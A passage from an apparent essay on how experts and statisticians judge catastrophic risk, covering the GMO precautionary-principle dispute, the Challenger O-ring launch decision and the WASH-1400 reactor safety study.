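Even contagious harm may die out on a well-connected network. Suppose each affected field passes a fault to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts in one field affects on average

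1/(1 − *R*)

fields in total, which is 2 fields when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *R* is 1.1, and the number of new fields varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), about 18% of outbreaks grow without limit. A map of the connections could look the same in all three cases. For a gene that escapes from a crop, *R* depends on how far the pollen travels, whether wild relatives flower at the same time, and how well the hybrids survive.

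The authors cite a work by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani that supports their position better than the defense they offered. On very large networks where a few members have vastly more connections than the rest, an infection can persist however weakly it spreads, so the pattern of connections does determine whether it can persist. But the infected share may be tiny, and someone would still have to find out whether crops and wild plants form such a network.

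### Objections from Parrott and Ropeik

Wayne Parrott, a plant geneticist at the University of Georgia, published his objections on his lab's website. He reads the paper as predicting a particular disaster, in which an escaped gene makes other crops so attractive that the whole world plants them, and a new disease then destroys the global food supply.

Parrott answers that no crop variety grows everywhere. Breeders have to fit each one to the local temperature, soil and day length, and this takes many more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Few if any plant disease strains occur worldwide, and farmers can protect a crop with chemicals while breeders develop resistant varieties. He adds that a conventionally bred plant could in theory cause the same disaster, and that the odds of either doing so are "almost zero".

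Taleb and his co-authors would probably say that they never committed to this scenario, and that ruling out one route to ruin does not rule out unknown ones. They could also say that a gene can spread more widely than any single variety, because breeders cross the same inserted gene into many locally adapted varieties. Reason cites the roughly 7,000 varieties of corn and 3,800 of soybean in American seed catalogs as evidence of diversity, but thousands of varieties can share one inserted gene and any weakness that comes with it.

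Something similar happened in 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop. Most of the country's hybrid corn then shared a trait, introduced by conventional breeding, that made the seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Seed companies soon went back to corn without the trait. The episode supports Taleb's side on the danger of giving many varieties the same trait, but it also supports Parrott on two points, since it involved no genetic engineering and the farmers recovered.

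Parrott's comparison with conventional plants raises a deeper problem for the argument from infinite harm. Suppose modified crops have a chance *p*₁ of causing global ruin and conventional crops a chance *p*₂, both above zero. Multiplying either chance by an infinite harm gives infinity, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing between the crops. Choosing the crop with the smaller chance of ruin would avoid this problem, but it requires knowing which chance is smaller, and the evidence for that is mostly biological.

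David Ropeik, a writer on how people perceive risk, made a related objection to the carpenter passage. He argued that the mathematics of ruin may not require knowledge of biology, but a claim that biological ruin could happen does. The authors would probably answer that they only need ruin to be possible, and that anyone who waits for a proven mechanism may be waiting for the disaster itself. This is a fair warning about delay, but it does not explain how someone without knowledge of biology would tell a real possibility from an imaginary one.

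The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a critique of an early draft, calls the mathematics rigorous and the biology naive. It gives the example of invasive species, which it considers far riskier than modified crops. They can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance eventually forms. Taleb and his co-authors told Charles that an invader has at least evolved within some ecosystem, whereas a modified plant is foreign to all of them. That would make the plant's effects harder to predict, but not necessarily larger.

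### Gelman and his readers

Andrew Gelman sympathized with the authors' concern about global risks, but said that this was "not really an answer" about what policy on these crops should be. Readers of his post made some of the best arguments on both sides.

One reader, who had made modified plants, wrote that genes also move between species in nature, that the sweet potatoes we eat carry DNA acquired this way, and that engineering is far more precise than many breeding methods. The authors reply that natural gene transfers have survived many generations of selection. Another reader answered the point about precision in statistical terms, and made the authors' case more clearly than they did. Breeding resembles drawing at random from a large set of gene combinations and throwing out the bad draws. Breeders have done this for so long that we know roughly how bad the side effects get. The side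 effects of engineering depend on gaps in the engineers' understanding, and we have no comparable sample from which to estimate them.

Several readers thought that "genetically modified organism" was too broad a category to have a single level of risk. Scientists have modified bacteria to make drugs, crops to resist pests, mosquitoes to be sterile, and viruses to be more dangerous. The authors would say that they classify technologies by process, and that targeted engineering of a complex system leaves the same kind of uncertainty whatever the product. But their concern about spread is a reason to separate these cases, because a sterile mosquito leaves no descendants.

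Peter Dorman, who had written on precaution for the journal *Ecological Economics*, argued from the history of regulation. When regulators revise the safe limit for a contaminant, they nearly always lower it. If each limit were an unbiased summary of the evidence, later revisions should raise it about as often as they lower it, just as prices in an efficient market move unpredictably. The pattern suggests that people in these fields tend to underestimate harm, and that regulators should allow for this in advance. Dorman's argument is statistical, but he thought no formula could apply it, because one has to know how knowledge has developed in the particular field.

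### Who is trespassing?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A famous trespasser was Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who wrongly promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment.

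Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it requires evidence or skills from several fields. His example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which geologists, climatologists, oceanographers and paleontologists all study. Whether a modified crop could ruin the global food supply is also a hybridized question, so an expert from one field can trespass on it without noticing.

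By this standard, Taleb and his four co-authors go beyond their expertise when they assert that modified genes will spread irreversibly, since none of them is a plant scientist. Parrott arguably goes beyond his when he puts the odds of disaster at "almost zero". He gives good biological reasons for thinking the odds are low, but estimating the chance of something that has never happened is a separate skill, and he offers no calculation. Charles mostly stays within his field by asking for evidence.

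Ballantyne considers three defenses a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, or the trespasser's skills transfer. The strong reading of the carpenter passage amounts to the first defense. The authors weakened that defense by answering Charles with biological evidence.

They have a better claim to the third, because the mathematics of ruin applies wherever its assumptions hold. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the depth changed, so a general principle can help in a new situation. But Ballantyne stresses that someone who brings a skill to another field still needs that field's evidence, and the boys could at least see where their shots landed.

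Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional claims about other fields. A probabilist is competent to say that *if* a harm could be worldwide and irreversible, a low probability for each exposure should not reassure us. This claim is the most valuable part of the 2014 paper. Someone who knows about plants has to judge whether genetically modified crops could cause such harm.

Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Taleb could use that question to argue that biologists, who had long spoken with authority on the safety of genetically modified crops, were claiming a subject that belonged to people who study risk.

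### Thirty years without a disaster

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about two decades of experience with these crops. Their committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from them were less safe than those from conventionally bred crops. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten few, and found no differences that it could attribute to the crops. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it warned that long-term ecological change is hard to assess. Weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkiller were a major problem for farmers. The committee wanted regulators to judge a new variety by its characteristics rather than by the method used to make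 it.

The strength of this record as evidence about danger depends on the kind of harm. If a modified food poisoned people or caused allergies, it would affect each eater more or less separately, so each serving would be a small test. Reason puts the number of servings to people and livestock in the trillions. After a trillion independent tests without a case of harm, we could be 95% confident that the chance of harm per serving was below about 3 in a trillion. Real monitoring would miss many cases, especially of slow diseases, but the record is still good evidence against common and rapid harms.

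An escaped gene that ruined the food supply would be one event for the whole planet, so servings are the wrong thing to count. Years may be a better unit, and only about thirty have passed since large-scale planting began. A technology with a 1% chance of causing a global disaster each year would have about a 74% chance of causing none in thirty years. The lack of a disaster so far is therefore only weak evidence that the crops don't carry a risk that large.

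*The Precautionary Principle* makes this point with Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger does not make the next one safe. Taleb would also reject any appeal to the National Academies' authority. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* he objects that scientists once agreed about trans fats and smoking too, and that a consensus that may change is a poor basis for risking the planet.

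He is right that thirty years cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, but they are not evidence for one either, and the 1% figure is only an illustration. Narrowing the range requires studying what could limit the damage, such as whether escaped genes help or handicap wild plants and whether farmers could replace a failing variety in time. The 2016 committee had evidence on some of this because it included people who study plants and farms.

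### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hope to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. Reason cites estimates that the deficiency causes 1.9 to 2.8 million preventable deaths a year, mostly among young children and women.

*The Precautionary Principle* notes that there are alternatives to this rice, such as adding vitamins to food, and argues that an error with the technology could do far more harm than an equal success would do good. It compares using hunger to argue for the technology with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Reason replies that poor people already face a loaded gun, in the form of disease and hunger. The two sides disagree about how to weigh the risk of ruin against deaths from vitamin deficiency,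 as well as about biology. If ruin counts as infinite harm, no finite number of such deaths can outweigh even a minute chance of it, and many people would reject the rule for that reason alone.

The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing, but in April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permits for the rice and an insect-resistant Bt eggplant. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the court granted petitioners including Greenpeace and the farmers' network Masipag a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. According to Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*, the court's reason was a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects.

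That phrase comes from the Rio Declaration. The 2014 paper requires asking whether the harm could be global or permanent, but a court can apply the phrase without doing so. The judges therefore did not test Taleb's argument, although he would presumably welcome the result.

The Philippine Rice Research Institute, which developed the rice with international partners, appealed. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ruling was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it. According to the Inquirer, the Supreme Court had halted trials of modified crops in an earlier case in 2015, then reversed itself a year later because the permits had expired and the trials were over, so that case ended without a clear answer.

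Philippine regulators nevertheless approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that Masipag wants the rice's release suspended, partly because it considers the risk assessment weak and partly because farmers may come to depend on company-owned seed.

ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event in autumn 2026 at which scientists briefed Philippine judges on modified corn and took them to a seed plant. ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, organized the event with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. Judges do need to learn some biology to rule on such cases, but it would be safer for them to learn it from people with no stake in the verdict.

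### Where Europe draws the line

The European Union has rewritten part of its law on modified plants with its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which covers plants whose developers edited the existing DNA or added DNA only from species that breeders could cross with the plant. The regulation takes effect on July 16, 2026, according to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026), but most of its provisions do not apply until two years later.

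The regulation divides plants into two categories. Plants in category 1 count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the older law on modified organisms. In these plants, an edit that replaces or inserts DNA may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, while a deletion may be any size. A plant may have no more than three such edits in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and no more than 20 modifications of all kinds per copy of its basic set of chromosomes. Plants that exceed these limits go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment. So do plants designed to tolerate weedkiller or to make a known insecticide, however small the change to their DNA.

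Plants with genes from species they could not cross with stay under the older, stricter law, because such genes might carry specific risks. Golden Rice and the tomato with a fish gene would fall under that law. To this extent, the European Union shares the concern raised in the paper about combining genes that have no history of occurring together.

The regulation conflicts with their view of targeting. Under the definition they gave Charles, every category 1 plant is a genetically modified organism, since someone deliberately changed its genes for an intended effect. The regulation exempts these plants because the same changes could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. Laboratories cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA sequences are identical, and two such plants should behave alike in a field. The authors could still object that a company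 might grow an edited plant on millions of acres before anyone had observed it for long, but that is a reason to introduce all new varieties slowly, however breeders made them.

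## The Space Shuttle: engineers, managers and statisticians

No genetically modified crop has caused a global disaster, so experts who disagree about that risk can't be checked against an outcome. NASA's Space Shuttle allows a better test. In the 1980s, managers, engineers and outside analysts all estimated the chance of losing a shuttle. By the time the program ended in 2011, shuttles had flown 135 times and two had broken up, killing everyone on board. The first was Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986.

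### How the booster joint worked

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the shuttle's thrust for the first two minutes. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each one in four main segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each of the three "field joints" between segments, the rim of the upper segment fitted into a slot in the lower one. Two rubber O-rings around the booster, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the remaining gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

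At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first O-ring into the gap and seal it. The same pressure bent the joint, widening the gap by up to 0.029 inches in about 0.6 seconds, so the squeezed rubber had to spring back fast enough to follow the moving metal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that an O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F. If the ring lagged, hot gas could get past it (blow-by) or eat into the rubber (erosion). The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28°F at its coldest point. The leaking gas burned through the booster's side and reached the shuttle's main fuel tank.

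Thiokol's designers had expected the joint to close under pressure. A test in 1977 showed that it opened, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in a series of memos. According to the Commission, Marshall's managers had accepted by the end of 1982 that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, but the flights continued. The people who knew the joint best had found its main weakness more than eight years before the accident, but they had not worked out how likely it was to destroy a shuttle.

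### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) reports answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

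NASA officials knew that other rockets failed far more often. They argued in a 1985 safety document that those rockets carried no people, whereas on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probability. Feynman asked why their figure then differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had estimated the risk more directly by counting past failures. Out of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that careful inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was about double. Weatherwax and Colglazier had also used the record of earlier solid rockets in 1983, when they estimated for the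 US Air Force that the chance of a booster failure was about 1 in 35 per flight.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | Whole shuttle |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Whole shuttle |
| Weatherwax and Colglazier | About 1 in 35 | Boosters |
| Past failures of mature solid rockets | About 1 in 25 | Boosters |
| Final record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 | Whole shuttle |

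The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been. Near the end of the program, NASA's own analysts estimated that the risk on the early flights had been about 1 in 10, so the engineers had probably been too optimistic as well. The single loss in the first 25 flights is compatible with that estimate, because a risk of 1 in 10 per flight gives a 27% chance of losing one shuttle or none.

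The counts of past rockets are the best support so far for the strong reading of the carpenter passage. Someone could make them without knowing how the shuttle's joint sealed, and they came much closer to the truth than NASA's figure. Making them did take some knowledge of rockets, to decide whether early failures of new designs belonged in the reference class. The counts also left out some ways to lose a shuttle, such as the damage that destroyed Columbia in 2003, when insulating foam broke off the fuel tank at launch and hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

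Engineers also disagreed among themselves. When Feynman asked how likely the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines were to fail, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. Even if the risk were 1 in 300 per flight, there would be about a 64% chance of such a record, so it does not show whether Marshall's engineers or Rocketdyne's were closer.

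NASA formally ranked the shuttle's parts by the consequences of failure rather than its likelihood. A "Criticality 1" part, such as the booster joint, had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) point out that such a part may be less of a threat than several parts that back one another up, if those parts fail often and tend to fail together. The ranking therefore gave managers a long list of parts that could kill a crew, but little help in deciding which ones to worry about.

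Managers relied on past success instead of probabilities. But 24 flights without a loss showed, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. Managers also misinterpreted damage to the O-rings. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion was a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack.

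### The evidence on the night before

An estimate of risk based on a count of past rockets does not depend on the temperature on launch day. On January 27, 1986, NASA had to decide whether to launch the next morning, after a night when the temperature might fall to 18°F. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers that afternoon, and in a teleconference that evening they recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

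They chose 53°F because it was the calculated temperature of the O-rings on the coldest flight so far, in January 1985. On that flight, gas had blown past the first O-ring in two field joints and left jet-black grease in front of the second. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, explained that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to seal. He later compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

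Boisjoly testified to the Commission that someone asked him to quantify his concern. He replied that he couldn't, and that he knew only that colder was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that a flight in October 1985, with the O-rings at 75°F, had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the blow-by at 53°F had been much worse.

The test results were mixed. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) describe an experiment by Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson, who squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Yet the joints had held in four test firings on the ground with the O-rings at 47°F to 50°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F,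 though not in a real joint.

The argument about temperature concentrated on flights that had suffered damage, and the Commission showed why this was a mistake. Seven earlier flights had field-joint damage, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread fairly evenly and, on their own, show no link with cold. The link appears when the undamaged flights are included. The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

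NASA never recovered the boosters from one of the warm flights, so inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. Anyone with a list of the flights and their temperatures could have made this comparison in a few minutes.

### What statisticians found afterward

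Statisticians later used the same flights to estimate the risk at a given temperature. Their main tool was logistic regression, which relates the chance *p* of a yes-or-no event to some measured quantity. Here the event is erosion of the first O-ring in a field joint, and the quantity is the joint's temperature *t* in degrees Fahrenheit. The model assumes that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

and the analyst finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed damage most probable. If *b* is negative, erosion becomes more likely as the joint gets colder.

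The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) includes a worked example of this method in an appendix, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. For joints prepared as Challenger's were, the fitted values are *a* = 8.3 and *b* = −0.17, which give the following estimates.

| Joint temperature | Chance of erosion in one joint | Expected number of eroded joints out of six |
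|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% | 0.1 |
| 60°F | 13% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 33% | 2.0 |
| 31°F | 95% | 5.7 |

The coldest earlier flight had two eroded joints, as the model predicts. The bottom row is much less certain, because 31°F, the predicted joint temperature for Challenger, is 22 degrees below anything in the data. The appendix gives that row a 90% confidence interval of 50% to 100%. Even this wide range assumes that the formula holds below 53°F, which no earlier flight had tested. The best reason to expect more trouble at 31°F came from Thompson's plates and what engineers knew about cold rubber.

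Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle, so the committee that wrote the appendix multiplied a chain of probabilities. It put the chance of erosion in the first ring at 95%, the chance of blow-by after erosion at 29%, and the chance that the second ring would then erode at 29%. The product is about 8% per joint. The last probability, that an eroded second ring would fail altogether, could not be estimated from the data because this had never happened, so the committee left it to a subject-matter expert. If it is 25%, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is about 11%, and if it is 100%, the chance is 39%. For the 25% case the committee's 90% interval ran from 1% to 12%, and it stressed that the whole calculation was only an illustration.

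In the best-known analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted similar regressions to the 23 flights and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would therefore have removed most of the danger, although even the risk at 60°F was at least 2,000 times the managers' figure for the whole shuttle.

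These analysts used only data from before the accident, but they knew which joint had failed and that cold was the main suspected cause. In January 1986 there were other suspected causes. Thiokol had changed the putty after the maker of the original stopped producing it. Crews also checked the seals with compressed air before each flight, and at higher pressures the air could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas through. One of the seven flights checked at 50 pounds per square inch had a damaged field joint, compared with six of the 15 checked at 200.

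The pressure of the check is an unlikely explanation for the damage on the four cold flights. All four were among those 15 checked at 200 pounds, but only two of the 11 warmer flights in that group had damage. The committee's regression included pressure and found that it had no significant effect on erosion in the field joints after allowing for temperature. A statistician could have separated the effects of temperature and pressure before the launch, but only after learning from the engineers that the air check was worth including.

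### Tufte's chart and the engineers' reply

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on displaying data, blamed the engineers' presentation. They had sent NASA 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that plot himself, using a score for total O-ring damage. He concluded that with such a chart "no one would have dared" to launch.

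Robison and colleagues answered that the engineers could not have drawn it, because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at all the launches, along with much other data, but he received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate the O-ring temperatures, because the two could differ. On the coldest flight, the air had reached 64°F by launch while the O-rings were still at 53°F.

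According to the reply, Tufte also misunderstood the danger. He treated blow-by as soot and thought the engineers should have concentrated on erosion, which was more common. The engineers were afraid that a cold ring would not seal at all, and the soot was only a trace left by escaping gas. Tufte also considered the ground firings barely relevant, but the engineers believed that a booster firing on its side strained the joints more than a launch. One would expect such mistakes from someone who knew more about data than about rockets.

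Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and not every charge in the paper holds up. Robison and colleagues say that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, but the Commission's table of damaged flights identifies the same kind of figures as calculated joint temperatures. Tufte's preference for erosion also makes statistical sense. Blow-by in a field joint had occurred on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, so a chart of how often it happened would have shown little. The engineers' evidence was that the colder flight had more and blacker soot, and Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are not much to generalize from.

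Tufte was right that the comparison with undamaged flights was the strongest evidence against launching, but he was unfair to blame the people who had asked for the data. NASA had the launch records, and its managers could have ordered the comparison at any time in the year after the coldest flight.

### The decision to launch

NASA's managers rejected the recommendation when they first heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He had some reason to question the limit of 53°F, which the engineers had picked because no shuttle had flown colder. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who argued against launching, said he could see why NASA took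 issue with it.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and Thompson went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the recommendation not to launch, but he and three other managers now reversed it.

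Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversed the burden of proof in the precautionary principle. Some of those involved disputed that the burden had shifted, and another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, thought the meeting was much like any other readiness review. If Lund and Boisjoly were right, though, the engineers' task was impossible, because at a 13% risk the shuttle would probably have survived, and no honest analysis could have proved that the joint would fail.

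A statistician might have helped by giving Boisjoly a number when someone asked him for one, and by pointing out that a risk can be far too high even when success is likely. But a number may not have changed the decision. Thiokol depended on NASA for its contract, NASA had a schedule to keep, and Lund knew the same things about the joint whether he was acting as an engineer or as a manager.

The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute, because Mulloy and his superior at Marshall considered it settled and did not report it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, including that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

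## Nuclear reactors: analysing the design against counting accidents

Before the shuttle flew, an analyst could count failures among thousands of earlier rockets. In the early 1970s nobody could estimate the risk of a meltdown at a large water-cooled reactor in the United States by counting past meltdowns, because none had happened. A 1957 government study had estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, relied on a poll of experts for the probability of such an accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but the Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

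The alternative was to calculate the risk from the design, an approach now known as probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the older agency in 1975, published the first full-scale attempt that October, the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years. They borrowed their methods from the Defense Department and NASA, whose shuttle managers later preferred "engineering judgment" to numbers of this kind.

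### From broken pipes to a probability

Uranium fuel continues to give off heat after a reactor shuts down because its radioactive fission products are still decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team concluded that only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity, so it looked for combinations of failures that would stop the cooling.

An event tree starts with one mishap and follows its possible consequences. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks. The outcome then depends on electric power, the emergency cooling system, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each can work or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences. An engineer can cross out about half of them because the other systems cannot work without electricity. For one type of reactor, the team narrowed about 130,000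 sequences to 78 that mattered.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. A reactor's emergency systems lose power if either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that runs their controls fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the analyst adds the two to get a chance of about 0.002 that at least one fails. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing. The branches continue down to valves, relays and wires, for which there are failure records, often from chemical plants or coal-fired power stations.

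One of the team's sequences begins with a loss of grid power, which happened about once every five years at a typical plant. The backup cooling pumps would then fail with a probability of 0.00015, and the grid would stay down for more than an hour with a probability of 0.2. The chance per reactor-year is

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

or about 1 in 170,000. Adding up all the sequences gave a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, there would be one chance in 200 of a melt each year.

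### Parts that fail together

Multiplying probabilities in this simple way assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a technician who leaves both valves shut. The chance that both fail is

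0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If the shared causes would also disable a third identical pump, adding one hardly helps. The chance of losing all three is still about 1 in 10,000, although the calculation for independent pumps gives 1 in a billion. A pump of a different kind in a separate room might help much more. To find out whether the shared fraction is a tenth or a hundredth, someone has to know where the pumps are, who maintains them and what they have in common.

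Rasmussen's team understood this problem and spent much of their time on it. They noticed, for example, that two reactors at one plant shared an emergency generator. If the grid failed, the generator could serve only one of them, which made the other's backup cooling nearly four times as likely to fail.

The team did worse when it could not trace the connection between failures. Some reactors shut down by inserting control rods into the core, and the team estimated the chance that three neighboring rods would all stick. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, three would fail together 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affected every rod, the chance would be 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion.

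In 1977, after much criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times the team's answer. Nothing about control rods favors one kind of average over the other.

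A single observation was more useful. During a test at a German reactor of American design, operators had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If monthly tests find such a fault after two weeks on average, the system is out of action for about 1/26 of a year per failure, and the chance that it fails when needed is

(1/659) × (1/26) ≈ 0.00006

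This was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. Lewis's group considered the staff's analysis far better than the original.

### A sound method with too little doubt

In their review, Lewis and colleagues called the method the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study overstated the risk by giving operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, but it also probably missed some common causes, which made the risk look smaller.

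The review group's members were sure, however, that the range of uncertainty was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had allowed a factor of 5 in either direction, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the failure rates of many parts were uncertain by factors of 10 or 100. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

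Some of the mistakes came from using probability without asking how a machine worked. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through electrical cables and disabled many safety systems. Operators needed relief valves to keep the pressure low, and the last four stopped working after five and a half hours because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank and the operators had used it up. Rasmussen's team assumed instead that such valves fail at random moments, after five and a half hours on average, and calculated a 63% chance that these would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

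Most readers saw only the study's executive summary, which compared the danger to life from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. A later NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), concedes that the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the calculations justified. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the agency as saying it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

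The power industry's researchers thought the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the study's error bars were 13 times too small, so the study's defenders and its reviewers agreed that it had claimed too much precision. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

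### Three Mile Island

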